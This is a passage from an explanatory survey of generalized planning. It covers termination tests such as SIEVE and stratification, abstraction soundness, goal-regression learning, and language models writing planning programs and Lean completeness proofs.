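| F0 → E0 | put | none |

E+ and F+ can reach each other, so they form a component. Inside it, the edge E+ → F+ lowers n and the edge F+ → E+ does not change n, so SIEVE deletes E+ → F+. The remaining edges lead from F+ to E+, then to F0 and then to E0. They form no cycle, so SIEVE accepts.

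If the put rule is changed to {H} ↦ {¬H, n?}, it gives four edges, from each of F+ and F0 to each of E+ and E0, all labelled n?. F0 can now lead back to E+, so the component grows to E+, F+ and F0. Pick still lowers n inside it, but the put edges might raise n again, so SIEVE can't delete anything. It rejects the policy, which can indeed run forever.

SIEVE needs several rounds to check some policies. Suppose someone is unpacking boxes, X is the number of unopened boxes, and Y is the number of items on the table. While there are items on the table, one rule puts them away, which lowers Y. When the table is empty, another rule opens a box, which lowers X and raises Y. SIEVE starts with X, which only falls, and deletes the box-opening edges. It can't start with Y, because opening a box raises Y, but once those edges are gone, Y only falls too. Bonet and Geffner use an abstract version of this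 example to show that a terminating policy may have no running-time limit that can be stated in advance, since a box may hold any number of items.

A policy that SIEVE accepts is structurally terminating, since the argument uses no facts about blocks or boxes. But acceptance does not guarantee that the policy reaches the goal. For example, a policy with no rules terminates immediately, whether or not it has reached the goal.

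### What SIEVE cannot accept

SIEVE can reject a policy that is acyclic on every instance of its class. Bonet and Geffner prove that a policy accepted by SIEVE never reaches the same combination of exact feature values twice in one run. If the values of its ℓ numerical features grow at most linearly with the number of atoms N, a run therefore takes at most on the order of Nˡ steps. But Towers of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, so SIEVE must reject every correct policy for it that uses a fixed set of such features.

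Bonet and Geffner give a correct policy for Tower of Hanoi with an odd number of disks. It has nine rules and four Boolean features, which track the relative sizes of the top disks and whether the smallest disk or another one moves next. With five disks, a run passes through 32 states, but four Boolean features have only 16 combinations of values, so some combination must recur. The policy terminates because of how disks and pegs work, which the rules don't describe.

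SIEVE's other limitation is the amount of computation it can need. The graph has 2ᵏ nodes for k features, so it has four nodes for clearing a block and 32,768 for the learned Sokoban policy with 15 features. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) notes that SIEVE gives the same result whatever order it deletes edges in, so it never has to undo a choice. SIEVE's running time is polynomial in the number of situations the policy reaches, but this number can double with every added feature. That may be acceptable for checking one finished policy, but it is awkward for a learner that has to rule out cycles while still choosing features.

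### Ranking the features

The learning algorithm GENEX uses stratification, a condition that takes less computation to check. Stratification relies on features having upper bounds as well as lower ones. An instance has finitely many objects, so each feature has a maximum in that instance, and a feature that only rises must eventually stop changing. A Boolean feature counts as rising when it becomes true and falling when it becomes false.

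Bonet and Geffner call a feature monotone if no rule can raise it or no rule can lower it, where a question mark counts as both. A feature f is monotone given another feature g if f is monotone in each of two sets of rules: those that can apply when g is zero and leave it unchanged, and those that can apply when g is positive and leave it unchanged. A policy is stratified if it meets two conditions:

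- Every rule forces at least one feature to change.
- The features can be ranked so that each feature of rank 0 is monotone, and each feature of higher rank is monotone given some feature of lower rank.

*Every stratified policy terminates.*

Suppose a stratified policy had an infinite run. Every step changes at least one of finitely many features, so some feature changes infinitely often. Since its values are bounded in both directions, it must rise and fall infinitely often. Let f be a feature of lowest rank among those that do this. Its rank can't be 0, because features of rank 0 are monotone and move in only one direction. So f is monotone given some g of lower rank.

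By the choice of f, the feature g does not rise and fall infinitely often, so it changes only finitely often. After its last change, g is either zero forever or positive forever, and the run uses only rules that can keep it that way. Those rules can move f in only one direction, so f can't rise and fall infinitely often, which contradicts the choice of f.

Geffner and Bonet apply the test to a policy learned for Blocksworld without a gripper, in an encoding that treats the table as an object. The policy has three features:

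- bwp is the number of objects that have only well-placed objects beneath them.
- t′ is the number of objects that are not in their target position.
- c is the number of clear objects.

All four rules require all three features to be positive, and they have these effects:

| Rule | bwp | t′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: increase bwp if possible | rises | may change | rises |
| R2: move a block to the table | same | same | rises |
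| R3: move a badly placed block | same | falls | rises |
| R4: move a badly placed block | same | falls | falls |

No rule lowers bwp, so it gets rank 0. The other two features aren't monotone, since R1 might raise t′ while R3 and R4 lower it, and three rules raise c while R4 lowers it. The next step uses only the rules that can leave bwp unchanged, which excludes R1. None of the remaining rules raises t′, so it gets rank 1. The rules that can leave t′ unchanged are R1 and R2, and both raise c, so c gets rank 2. Every rule changes c, so both conditions hold and the policy terminates on any number of blocks.

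The version of SIEVE described above would reject this policy, because bwp never falls and that version relies only on the lower bound of zero. *Hierarchical Decompositions and Termination Analysis for Generalized Planning* (Srivastava, 2022) describes a later version, Progress-Sieve, that can also use upper bounds.

Finding a ranking takes polynomial time. The test first ranks the monotone features and then repeatedly compares each unranked feature with each ranked one, considering zero and positive values separately. For the original block-clearing policy, n gets rank 0 and H gets rank 1. In the altered policy, neither feature is monotone, so the test fails at the first stage.

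A broader version, k-stratification, allows a feature to be monotone given up to k other features taken together. The computation needed to check it is exponential only in k. Some terminating policies are not k-stratified for any k, so a failed test does not prove that the rules allow an infinite run. Bonet and Geffner report that a low k is usually enough, and GENEX uses k = 1.

### When every change is exactly one

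Both tests treat the size of each numeric change as unknown, even though many domains specify it. For example, when a robot picks up a ball, the number of balls on the floor falls by exactly one. In *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning with Baggable Types*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2025) study bounded qualitative numeric planning, in which every change is one unit.

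One example is a policy that repeats three actions until X reaches zero. The first two lower X and the third raises it. If every change is one unit, X falls by one each time through the loop. Starting from 3, its values are 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, and the policy stops. SIEVE still rejects this policy because X rises somewhere in the loop. That would be correct if the amounts were unknown, since the policy could subtract 1 twice, add 2, and continue forever.

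Any policy that terminates under changes of unknown size also terminates when every change is exactly one, because that is a special case. So any policy that SIEVE accepts still terminates. But when the exact amounts are known, termination is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every policy whether it terminates.

Policies with exact counters can perform computations. For example, a policy can double a number by lowering one counter to zero and raising another by two for each unit it removes. Dong and colleagues point out that policies over such counters can represent arbitrary abacus programs, which are simple counter machines capable of any computation. An algorithm that decided termination for all these policies would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. With qualitative changes, a policy cannot keep count, because three decreases may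 or may not cancel three increases, so SIEVE can give a definite answer in every case.

An algorithm for exact changes can still be sound, meaning that whenever it reports termination, the policy does terminate. Dong and colleagues first run SIEVE and then examine the components that remain. If each is a simple loop in which some counter falls more often than it rises, the policy terminates. Otherwise the algorithm returns "unknown". The loop above passes this test, but the test doesn't cover components with nested loops.

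Srivastava's algorithm, GenSieve, is designed for such components. It applies to controllers, which are policies with a finite memory, and it allows counters to change by any fixed amount. Nested loops are difficult because a run can go around an inner loop any number of times before it continues around the outer one, so there are infinitely many paths to consider. GenSieve reduces them to a finite number by taking the graph apart:

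1. It removes one node from each component. If smaller components remain, it does the same to them, until there are no cycles left.
2. It treats each inner component as a single node of the component around it. It then lists the paths that lead from each removed node back to itself, as well as the cycle-free paths through each component.
3. It adds up the changes along each path. If every path lowers some counter overall, and no path raises that counter overall, the policy terminates.
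4. Otherwise it looks for counters that fall overall on every path that affects them. It deletes the edges that lower these counters, since no run can use them infinitely often, and starts again. If there is nothing to delete, it answers "unknown".

In the loop that subtracts twice and adds once, only one path leads back to the removed node, and its total change is −1, so GenSieve reports termination. The same reasoning works when the amounts are uncertain, if every decrease has a known minimum and every increase a known maximum. Rules of the form n↓ and n↑ don't contain these numbers, so somebody has to get them from the domain.

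Srivastava shows six randomly generated controllers, with 4 to 10 memory states, for which SIEVE could not establish termination. GenSieve proved termination for each in at most two seconds. These examples were selected, so they show that GenSieve can prove more than SIEVE but not how often it succeeds. In the worst case, its running time is exponential in the number of nodes that remain after it has collapsed the inner components. Its answer can also depend on which nodes it removes. For one controller with six states, GenSieve reported termination with one choice and "unknown" with another. Trying several choices is safe because a report of termination is correct whichever choice led to it.

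### Adding termination to the abstraction

A planner searching the graph of situations for a policy can also use these tests to check each candidate it finds. But Bonet and Geffner note that the number of candidates can be doubly exponential in the number of variables, so it would be better if the abstract problem excluded impossible infinite runs from the start.

In *Generalized Planning: Non-Deterministic Abstractions and Trajectory Constraints*, Bonet, De Giacomo and colleagues (2017) give an example with a single counter X, the goal X = 0, and the policy "if X is positive, decrease it". In the abstraction, decreasing a positive value can lead either to zero or to another positive value, so the abstraction alone doesn't rule out an endless run of decreases. An earlier theorem guaranteed that a solution to such an abstraction also solved a concrete problem, but only if the policy terminated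 on that problem.

This condition is necessary because different problems can have the same abstraction. Suppose the "decrease" action works normally except at X = 5, where it raises X. The possible steps between "zero" and "positive" are still the same, but a run that starts at 8 falls to 5, rises again, and never reaches zero. The abstraction describes single steps correctly, but it leaves out the fact that a counter can't keep falling forever, which is a fact about whole runs.

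A trajectory constraint adds such a fact to the abstraction by restricting which infinite runs are possible. The constraint for X is that if a run decreases X infinitely often and increases it only finitely often, then X is zero infinitely often. Bonet, De Giacomo and colleagues prove that if a policy solves the abstraction under a constraint, it also solves every concrete problem in the class whose infinite runs all satisfy that constraint.

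This holds because replacing each state in a run on such a problem with what the policy can observe in it gives a run of the same policy on the abstraction. That abstract run satisfies the constraint, so it reaches the goal, and since the goal is observable, the concrete run reaches it too. Termination needs no separate proof, but someone must still show that the concrete problems satisfy the constraint. Normal counters satisfy it, but the problem with the faulty action at 5 does not.

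If the constraint is a formula of linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens "eventually" or "infinitely often", existing methods can construct a policy automatically. In the worst case, this takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For counters, Bonet, De Giacomo and colleagues proposed a translation into ordinary planning with uncertain outcomes, for which efficient planners exist. Bonet and Geffner later found a counterexample to this translation and proposed a correct version. The new translation takes polynomial time and removes the need for a separate termination test, but finding a policy can still take exponential time.

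## How can a policy be shown to reach the goal in every instance?

A policy that always stops may still stop without reaching the goal. To solve every instance, it must also be closed and safe. A termination test can't establish either property, because it uses only the policy's rules. For example, a rule may call for picking up a ball, but whether there is a ball to pick up depends on the domain and the states that can occur in it.

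### Proof by hand

In their correctness proofs, Francès and colleagues first show that the policy allows a move in every alive state, whether or not the policy ever reaches that state. They then look for a function γ that gives each state a value from some ordered set and falls with every move the policy allows:

γ(s′) < γ(s).

Such a function rules out infinite runs on every instance, as D2L's countdown labels do on the training instances. A policy that passes both steps is closed and acyclic, so it solves every instance if the domain has no dead ends.

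Usually γ is a tuple of counts. The smaller of two tuples is the one with the smaller count at the first position where they differ, so (1, 5, 9) is smaller than (2, 0, 0).

D2L's policy for Gripper is a good example. Its features are R (the robot is in room B), m (the number of balls it carries) and b (the number of balls not yet in room B, including any in the grippers). The proof relies on these facts about valid states:

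- There are two rooms, A and B, and the robot is in one of them.
- Every ball is in room A, in room B or in a gripper.
- A gripper that holds no ball is free to pick one up.
- The goal is to have every ball in room B.

Gripper has no dead ends, because the robot can always carry the remaining balls across. In an alive state at least one ball is missing from room B, so b is positive. That leaves four cases:

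- The robot is in room A without a ball. Some ball is not in room B, and no gripper holds it, so it must be in room A. The robot can pick it up, which raises m and changes neither R nor b, as the rule for this case requires.
- The robot is in room A with a ball. It can go to room B, which changes only R.
- The robot is in room B with a ball. It can drop the ball, which lowers m and b.
- The robot is in room B without a ball. It can go back to room A, which again changes only R.

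The policy therefore has a move in every alive state. For γ, Francès and colleagues use four numbers: the balls in room A, the balls the robot holds while in room A, the balls it holds while in room B, and a final number that is 1 if the robot is in room B and 0 otherwise. With two balls, the run looks like this:

| Move | Balls in A | Held in A | Held in B | Robot in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
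| pick up a ball | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| go to room B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| drop the ball | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| go back to room A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pick up a ball | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| go to room B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| drop the ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is smaller than the one above it, for any number of balls. Picking up a ball lowers the first number. Going to room B with a ball lowers the second number without changing the first. Dropping a ball there lowers the third without changing the first two. The robot goes back only with empty grippers, so the first three numbers stay the same and the last one falls. The rules allow no other moves. For example, the robot can't drop a ball in room A, because no rule for that room lowers m.

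The facts about valid states are essential. If there were a third room with a ball in it, the robot could stand in room A with empty grippers and nothing to pick up, and the policy would have no move even though b was still positive. The PDDL domain file doesn't contain these facts. Francès and colleagues instead assume that the instance class implicitly defines which states are valid.

Finding a move for every alive state can take more thought. The policy for Blocksworld without a gripper moves misplaced blocks to the table and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. A block is misplaced if it, or any block below it, is not where the goal puts it. If some misplaced block is off the table, the top block of its tower is misplaced too, and the policy can move that block to the table. Otherwise all misplaced blocks are on the table, and at least one has a goal position with only correctly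 placed blocks beneath it. No other block can be in that position, because it would be misplaced and off the table, so the policy can move the block there. γ can be the number of misplaced blocks followed by the number of blocks off the table.

In a domain with dead ends, these two steps are not enough, since a run could end in one. This is why the argument for Spanner is only informal. Under the policy, the man never leaves a location that still has a spanner, so the number of spanners he has missed never rises. A full proof would also have to show that missing a spanner is the only way to enter a dead end.

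In this approach, people supply everything, including the facts about valid states, the tuple and the case analysis, and no program checks the result. The approach can use any mathematical argument, so in principle it excludes no type of domain, but in practice somebody has to understand what the policy's features mean.

### Plans that come with their own conditions

Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein automate much of this work with Aranda-Learn, an algorithm from *A new representation and associated algorithms for generalized planning* (2010). Like their 2008 algorithm, it turns a plan for one instance into a plan with loops and describes the instances that the new plan solves. No algorithm can compute this description for every plan with loops, because such plans can represent arbitrary programs. Aranda-Learn therefore handles only plans without nested loops, in domains where it can predict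 the effect of each step.

The algorithm groups objects by role. An object's role is the set of one-place predicates that are true of it, such as being a crate and being at the dock. For each role, an abstract state records only whether there are no objects, one or several, so it represents five crates at the dock the same way as fifty.

Aranda-Learn runs the original plan on abstract states. If the same abstract state comes up twice with the same next action, the steps in between could form a loop. The algorithm accepts the loop if it changes the number of objects in some role, and then computes how many times the loop can run and when it will end.

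Suppose a truck that holds one object carries objects from L1 to L2, and the goal is to leave exactly one at L1. Let r be the initial number of objects at L1. Each round trip removes one object, so r − k are left after k trips. The loop repeats until one object is left, which happens when k = r − 1. The plan therefore works for every r > 1 and takes exactly r − 1 trips.

A loop may involve many roles and several branching points, and each branch depends on comparing a count with a constant. If **r** is the list of counts at the start and **Δ** is the change in one round, the counts after k rounds are **r** + k**Δ**. Since the change is the same every time, a comparison that holds in the first and last rounds also holds in all the rounds in between. Aranda-Learn therefore needs the conditions for only those two rounds, however large k is. Srivastava and colleagues prove that an instance reaches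 the desired final state along this path if and only if it satisfies the resulting conditions.

| Problem | Instances the plan solves | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering crates one at a time | at least 3 crates and 2 locations | 70 seconds |
| Rebuilding a two-coloured tower in stripes | at least 4 pairs of blocks | 67 seconds |
| Reaching the corner of a grid | grids of at least 2 by 3 squares | 7 seconds |

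Computing the conditions took at most 0.02 seconds in every test, and almost all the time went into running the plan on abstract states. The computed plans leave out only small instances, which an ordinary planner can easily solve.

The guarantee requires that counts alone determine which branch an action takes, and that each action changes the counts by fixed amounts. Domains with only one-place predicates meet both requirements, and so do some versions of Blocksworld and delivery. The first requirement failed in one test, where the agent had to sense the colour of a block. The algorithm still produced conditions, but they were necessary rather than sufficient.

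With Aranda-Learn, the instance class is a result of the computation, so it may not be the class that someone wanted to solve. Srivastava, Immerman and colleagues (2011) start from a given class in *Directed Search for Generalized Plans Using Classical Planners*. Their algorithm keeps a list of open nodes, which are points where the plan ends without having reached the goal. It begins with an empty plan and repeats three steps:

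1. Choose an open node and generate a small concrete instance of the situation there.
2. Solve this instance with an ordinary planner.
3. Generalize the solution and merge it into the plan, adding a loop only if every pass through it lowers the number of objects in some role.

If no open nodes remain, the plan solves every instance in the class. Each loop lowers a count that can't fall below zero, so every run ends. The algorithm also ensures that some action is possible wherever the plan continues, so a run can end only where the plan ends. With no open nodes, every such point satisfies the goal.

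The algorithm found plans for nine problems, including delivery, sorting and reversing a linked list, and proved all nine plans complete. Each problem took 3 to 9 calls to the planner and between 70 seconds and 32 minutes. These figures come from runs whose first example had several objects in each role. When the examples started with one object per role, the plan for reversing a list was still correct, but the proof failed because two open nodes remained, although no execution of the plan could reach them. Abstract states can include situations that never arise, so a leftover open node doesn't show that the plan is wrong.

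For both algorithms, people have to write constraints that describe valid states, such as that each crate has exactly one destination, and choose the predicates that define roles. Aranda-Learn also needs an example plan with about five objects in each role that varies. The methods have trouble with domains where one-place predicates don't capture progress, and the 2011 algorithm can't recognize that an open node is unsolvable. In its grid problems, the number of rows was fixed at three, five or six, and only their length could vary.

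### Solving a simpler problem instead

Another approach is to replace the domain with a small abstract problem, solve that, and translate the solution back. For block clearing, the abstract problem needs only H (the gripper is full) and n (the number of blocks above the target A), and its two actions correspond to the "pick" and "put" rules. A mapping translates n into the number of blocks x for which on⁺(x, A) is true, and "pick" into unstacking a clear block above A.

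A concrete state and an abstract state match if each abstract variable has the same value as its translation. Dong and colleagues call an abstraction sound if every concrete instance has an abstract counterpart with these properties:

- Their initial states match.
- In matching states, an abstract action is possible exactly when its translation is. Each outcome of one matches some outcome of the other.
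- When two states match, either both satisfy their goals or neither does.

An abstraction is complete if every abstract instance also has a concrete counterpart. "Complete" has a different meaning in "completeness proof", where it concerns a plan.

*A plan solves a sound and complete abstraction if and only if its translation solves the concrete problem.*

If an abstraction is sound, a plan that solves it can be translated to solve every concrete instance. Soundness guarantees that each concrete instance has an abstract instance that matches it at the start. Each translated action then leads to a state that matches the result of the abstract action. Since the abstract run reaches its goal, the concrete run does too.

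Without completeness, an abstraction might have no solution even though the real problem has one. Suppose an abstraction of Gripper counts the balls the robot holds and allows the count to start at five, although the robot has only two grippers. No concrete instance matches this start, but a plan for the abstraction would still have to handle it.

Using this theorem requires showing that the abstraction is sound for infinitely many instances. *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (Cui, Kuang and Liu, 2022) reviews earlier attempts. In 2019, Bonet, Francès and Geffner learned abstractions from sample instances, but soundness was guaranteed only for those samples. In the same year, Bonet and three other co-authors showed how to derive a logical formula that describes a set of instances on which an abstraction is sound. The computation then determines the class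 of instances, as it does in Aranda-Learn.

Cui and colleagues instead check a given abstraction against a given class. Their system generates formulas in first-order logic for four conditions:

1. Every concrete initial state satisfies the translated description of the abstract one.
2. Each abstract action is possible exactly when its translation is.
3. Each translated action has the effects that the abstract action describes.
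4. Whenever the translated abstract goal is true, the concrete goal is true.

The system passes the formulas to Z3, an automatic solver for logical problems. Solvers of this kind don't support counting, so the system expresses a statement such as "n falls by one" as the requirement that exactly one object loses the property that n counts and no object gains it. The length of this formula doesn't depend on how many blocks are in a tower.

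Cui and colleagues tested seven domains, including block clearing, Gripper and a simple logistics problem. The system verified all seven abstractions, each in 3.5 to 10.2 seconds. Three came from the earlier learning method and four were written by hand. The experiment included no unsound abstractions, so it didn't test how the system handles them. The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the system may reject a sound abstraction.

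People must supply the abstraction, the mapping and a list of facts that hold in all reachable states. For block clearing, for example, the list must rule out states in which the gripper holds A, because n is zero there but A isn't clear. The system also requires that each abstract action has a single outcome, that its translation contains no loops, and that counters change by exactly one. A verified abstraction must still be solved, which involves a termination test such as SIEVE.

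Dong and colleagues generate the abstraction automatically from a single instance. They look for "bags" of interchangeable objects or tuples of objects. In their version of Gripper, a robot must move four white balls from the first room to the second and four black balls from the second to the first. The robot can carry the white balls in any order, so the number of white balls in a room can replace a list of their names. The method introduces a counter for each bag, and an abstract action moves an arbitrary member of one bag to another.

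Dong and colleagues prove that this abstraction is sound and complete for a class of domains they call "proper baggable". The result covers every instance with the same bags as the original, whatever the sizes of the bags. An instance with four white and four black balls can therefore yield a plan for any number of each.

Nobody has to write the abstraction or prove it sound, but the domain must belong to the right class. For example, if each block has its own place in a goal tower, the blocks are not interchangeable, and counting them loses information the plan needs. The abstract problem may also be hard to solve, because its counters change by exactly one and the termination test for such problems sometimes returns "unknown".

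### Problems with a helpful form

For some restricted problems, a finite amount of testing can show that a policy reaches the goal in every instance. Hu and Levesque proved a correctness result in 2010 for what they called one-dimensional planning problems. According to the 2011 paper by Srivastava and colleagues, the instances of such a problem differ in one number, which actions can only lower.

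This restriction is powerful because a plan with finite memory eventually repeats itself. Suppose that each action lowers the number by one or leaves it unchanged, and that the plan can only test whether it is zero. Let there be N possible combinations of the plan's memory and the rest of the world's state. While the number is positive, the current combination determines what happens next. Some combination must therefore recur after at most N decreases, and the run then repeats the same cycle. So whatever combination the run is in when the number reaches zero, some starting value of N or less leads to the same combination at zero. If the plan works for all starting values up to N, it works for all larger ones too.

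People have to show that the problem has this form, and many simple problems don't. Ordinary block clearing doesn't qualify, because the gripper can put a block back on the tower and raise the count. A grid whose height and width both vary doesn't qualify either, because its instances differ in two numbers.

Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) use a different kind of structure in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*. Their planner, Moose, suits domains in which an agent can achieve the parts of a goal one after another, such as delivering packages. It learns as follows:

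1. Put the goal atoms of a training problem in some order, and find a shortest plan for the first one alone. Continue from the resulting state with the next atom. By default, Moose tries up to three orders per problem.
2. Work backwards through each plan to find the facts that its remaining actions need. This is goal regression.
3. Replace the objects in these facts and actions with variables, which gives a rule for other objects too.

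If g is the set of facts needed after action a, the set needed before it is

regr(g, a) = (g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a),

where add(a) contains the facts that a makes true and pre(a) its preconditions. The formula applies if a adds at least one fact in g and deletes none of them.

In Chen and colleagues' example, a robot and a dog are in the kitchen, a cake is in the backyard, and the goal is to have the cake in the kitchen. The robot goes to the backyard, picks up the cake, returns and puts it down. Before the last action, the only facts needed are that the robot is in the kitchen and holds the cake, so the dog's location is dropped. Replacing the specific objects and locations with variables gives the rule "if the robot is at a location and holds an object that belongs there, put it down". Going back one more step gives a rule with two actions, "move there and put it down", and the whole plan yields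 four rules.

To solve a new problem, Moose repeatedly finds the rules that fit the current state and an unachieved goal atom, and applies the one with the fewest actions. The four rules from the cake example solve every instance in which the robot starts in the kitchen with a free hand and all the required objects belong in the kitchen. Each delivery puts one more object in place, returns the robot to the kitchen with a free hand, and doesn't disturb the objects already delivered. The number of deliveries left therefore falls until it reaches zero.

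The same rules fail if the robot starts in a garage and the cake is in the backyard. In the training plan, the robot's starting point and the cake's destination were both the kitchen, so the fourth rule uses one variable for both. No rule covers a robot that starts at a third location, and Moose needs another training problem to learn such a rule.

Chen and colleagues prove conditions under which Moose learns a valid generalized plan. As the delivery example illustrates, such a guarantee requires that the training problems cover all the relevant situations and that achieving one goal does not spoil another. Spanner violates the second requirement, because a shortest plan for tightening one nut collects only one spanner, and the man can't go back for another when he gets to the next nut. In Blocksworld, the agent may have to take apart a correct pair of blocks to move the lower one. The number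 of unachieved goals can then rise, so the simple argument for deliveries doesn't work there.

Moose needs a domain description, training problems and a planner that finds shortest plans, but no hand-written features or abstraction. Chen and colleagues tested it on domains where finding some plan is easy but finding a shortest one is hard. It outperformed leading planners in learning efficiency, the share of problems solved and plan quality. The rules it learns can also narrow the search of an ordinary planner, and the paper gives conditions under which that planner still finds a shortest plan.

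## Can a language model write both the policy and its proof?

The automatic proofs described so far work only in domains with a convenient structure, such as those where counting objects is enough. Experts can write proofs by hand for more domains, but they must do so for each new policy. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on text and code, can now do part of that work. At first they wrote general policies as ordinary programs that passed tests. In 2026 a language model also wrote proofs that its programs solve every instance in a class, and a computer checked the proofs.

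### Programs that pass tests

In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a domain file and two small training problems. The model summarized the domain in words, described a strategy, and then implemented it in Python. They asked for a strategy "without using search" because GPT-4 otherwise often proposed a search algorithm. An automatic loop ran the program on the training problems and reported any failure to the model, which could revise its code up to four times.

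The programs solved at least 80% of the test problems in four of the seven domains, averaged over ten runs. They solved 60% in Heavy, where items must go into a box in order of weight. PG3, the rule-learning method that had succeeded in the other six domains, solved none of the Heavy problems because its rules can only compare items in pairs. They can't identify the heaviest item overall, whereas a Python program can sort the items by weight.

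GPT-4 solved only 10% of the Spanner problems. It usually went wrong when choosing the strategy, because it assumed that the man could walk back along the corridor. The corridor's links are one-way, but this is specified only in the individual problems.

Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, added a way to correct the strategy before any code exists. The model writes the strategy as pseudocode, a structured description halfway between English and a program. It then follows the pseudocode to produce plans for six small problems, and VAL, a standard plan checker, looks for errors. The model diagnoses each error and revises the pseudocode. Later it writes several versions of the program, and the system keeps the best. The best set-up solved 82% of the test problems on average across 17 domains. In 14 domains,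 at least one of three runs solved every test problem.

The researchers analysed the programs with full coverage by hand and concluded that each solves every problem its domain's generator can produce. They also described problems outside the generators' range on which the programs fail:

- In Ferry, the programs fail if a car is already on board at the start.
- In Delivery, two of the three programs assume that the deliverer starts at the home base.
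- In Miconic, the programs work out which building a floor belongs to from the floor's name, so they fail if the names follow another pattern.
- In Spanner, the program fails if some nuts are not at the end of the corridor, or if the goal also specifies where the man must finish.

None of these weaknesses affected coverage, since no test problem exposed them.

A program can also pass every test and still produce needlessly long plans. To shorten them, *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) evolves a population of Python programs. The language model combines and modifies the programs that give the shortest plans on the training problems, and the system discards the worst. The final programs solved all 30 test problems in each of eight domains. They averaged 0.91 on a score where 1 means the shortest plan found by any method compared, while a leading planner given 30 minutes per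 problem averaged 0.93. Evolving a program cost an average of $1.82 per domain. In Sokoban, the model tried to write a search algorithm, but the resulting program solved no problems.

In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) guarantee that every plan their system returns is valid, without analysing the program the language model writes. They call this property soundness. If the program chooses an impossible action, a wrapper replaces it with a random possible one, and the system returns a plan only after reaching the goal. But the program may enter a dead end or keep acting forever without reaching the goal. Ruling this out for every instance requires a completeness proof.

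### Stating the theorem in Lean

In their 2026 paper on provably complete plans, Stein and colleagues have a language model write both the program and its completeness proof in Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof and rejects any proof with a gap, so the model's reasoning doesn't have to be trustworthy.

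Before anyone can prove anything about a PDDL domain in Lean, the domain has to exist there. A conventional program, with no language model involved, does the translation:

- Each object becomes a natural number. A plan therefore can't depend on object names, as the Miconic programs did.
- Each predicate becomes a function that returns true or false. For example, link(a, b) is true if a link leads from location a to location b.
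- A goal assigns each changeable atom the value true, the value false, or no requirement.
- Each action schema becomes two functions. One states the preconditions and the other computes the next state.

For example, the precondition of walk(a, b, m) is that the man m is at location a and that a link leads from a to b. Its effect makes at(m, b) true and at(m, a) false and leaves everything else unchanged.

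Two more functions deal with whole plans. ValidPlan(π, s) states that the actions of the plan π are applicable in order from state s, and runPlan(π, s) computes the final state. Because runPlan applies an action's effects even if its preconditions don't hold, a correct plan must satisfy ValidPlan as well as reach the goal. Without ValidPlan, a plan that tightens every nut from the far end of the corridor with no spanner could count as correct.

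Stein and colleagues argue that the translation preserves the meaning of the domain. Applying an action in PDDL and then translating the result gives the same state as translating first and then applying the action in Lean. By induction, the same is true of whole plans, so a plan that is correct in Lean is correct for the original problem. The kernel doesn't check this argument or the translation program, so users must trust both.

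The generalized plan is a function called solve, which takes an initial state s and a goal g and returns a list of actions. The validity constraints are two further conditions, ValidInit(s) and ValidGoal(s, g). For Spanner, they include these requirements:

- There are at least as many spanners as nuts.
- Links connect only locations, and no chain of links leads from a location back to itself.
- All nuts are loose at the start.
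- The goal requires every nut to be tight.

The second requirement concerns chains of any length. Lean's logic can state such conditions directly, unlike first-order logic.

The completeness theorem is:

*For all s and g, if ValidInit(s) and ValidGoal(s, g), then ValidPlan(solve(s, g), s) and SatisfiesGoal(runPlan(solve(s, g), s), g).*

In words, `solve` returns a correct plan for every valid instance. Infinitely many pairs of `s` and `g` can satisfy the constraints, so one proof covers infinitely many instances.

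The theorem has no termination clause because Lean accepts an ordinary recursive function only if it can establish that the recursion ends, and `solve` returns a finite list. The theorem also doesn't limit the length of the plan or the time needed to compute it, so a program that searches through all states could satisfy the theorem. But a completeness proof for that program would still have to show that every valid instance has a solution, which usually requires a general strategy.

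### A plan for Spanner

The program that the model wrote for Spanner works as follows:

1. Find the man and his location.
2. Pick up every usable spanner there.
3. If a link leads onward, walk to the next location and return to step 2.
4. When there is no onward link, go through the nuts. For each loose nut, find a usable spanner that the man is carrying and tighten the nut with it.

In one of the paper's examples, Bob starts at the shed, and there are two loose nuts at the gate. Two locations, each with one spanner, lie between the shed and the gate. The program returns seven actions: walk, pick up, walk, pick up, walk, tighten, tighten.

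The function solve receives the goal but never uses it, since the constraints already require every nut to be tight. If the goal also required Bob to finish at the shed, the program would return the same seven actions and fail.

Step 3 could repeat forever if the corridor were a loop. To meet Lean's termination requirement, the program carries a counter that starts at the number of objects in the instance and falls by one with every walk. When it reaches zero, the man stops walking. The program therefore ends on any input, but the proof has to show that the counter never runs out before he reaches the gate. The counter is large enough because the man never visits a location twice, and there are fewer locations than objects.

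A proof must also show that he never runs out of spanners. He arrives with all of them, and there are at least as many spanners as nuts. Each tightening uses up one spanner and leaves one fewer loose nut, so there is always a usable spanner for the next loose nut. A person can follow this argument in a minute, but in Lean the model needed 46 declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems) in addition to the 104 it was given with the task.

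### Writing and repairing the proof

The model, GPT-5.6-Sol, was given more than the domain file. People supplied the validity constraints, based on problem generators, example problems and descriptions of each domain. They also supplied invariants, which are facts that are true in every reachable state, for example that each nut is either loose or tight. The strategies came from pseudocode that language models had written for the 2025 study. The researchers checked this pseudocode and corrected it where necessary.

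The model received the invariants, though it could in principle have derived them from the constraints on initial states and the action schemas. It still had to prove that every action preserves them, and it had up to five attempts. A separate program generated routine lemmas, for example that walking doesn't change which spanners the man carries.

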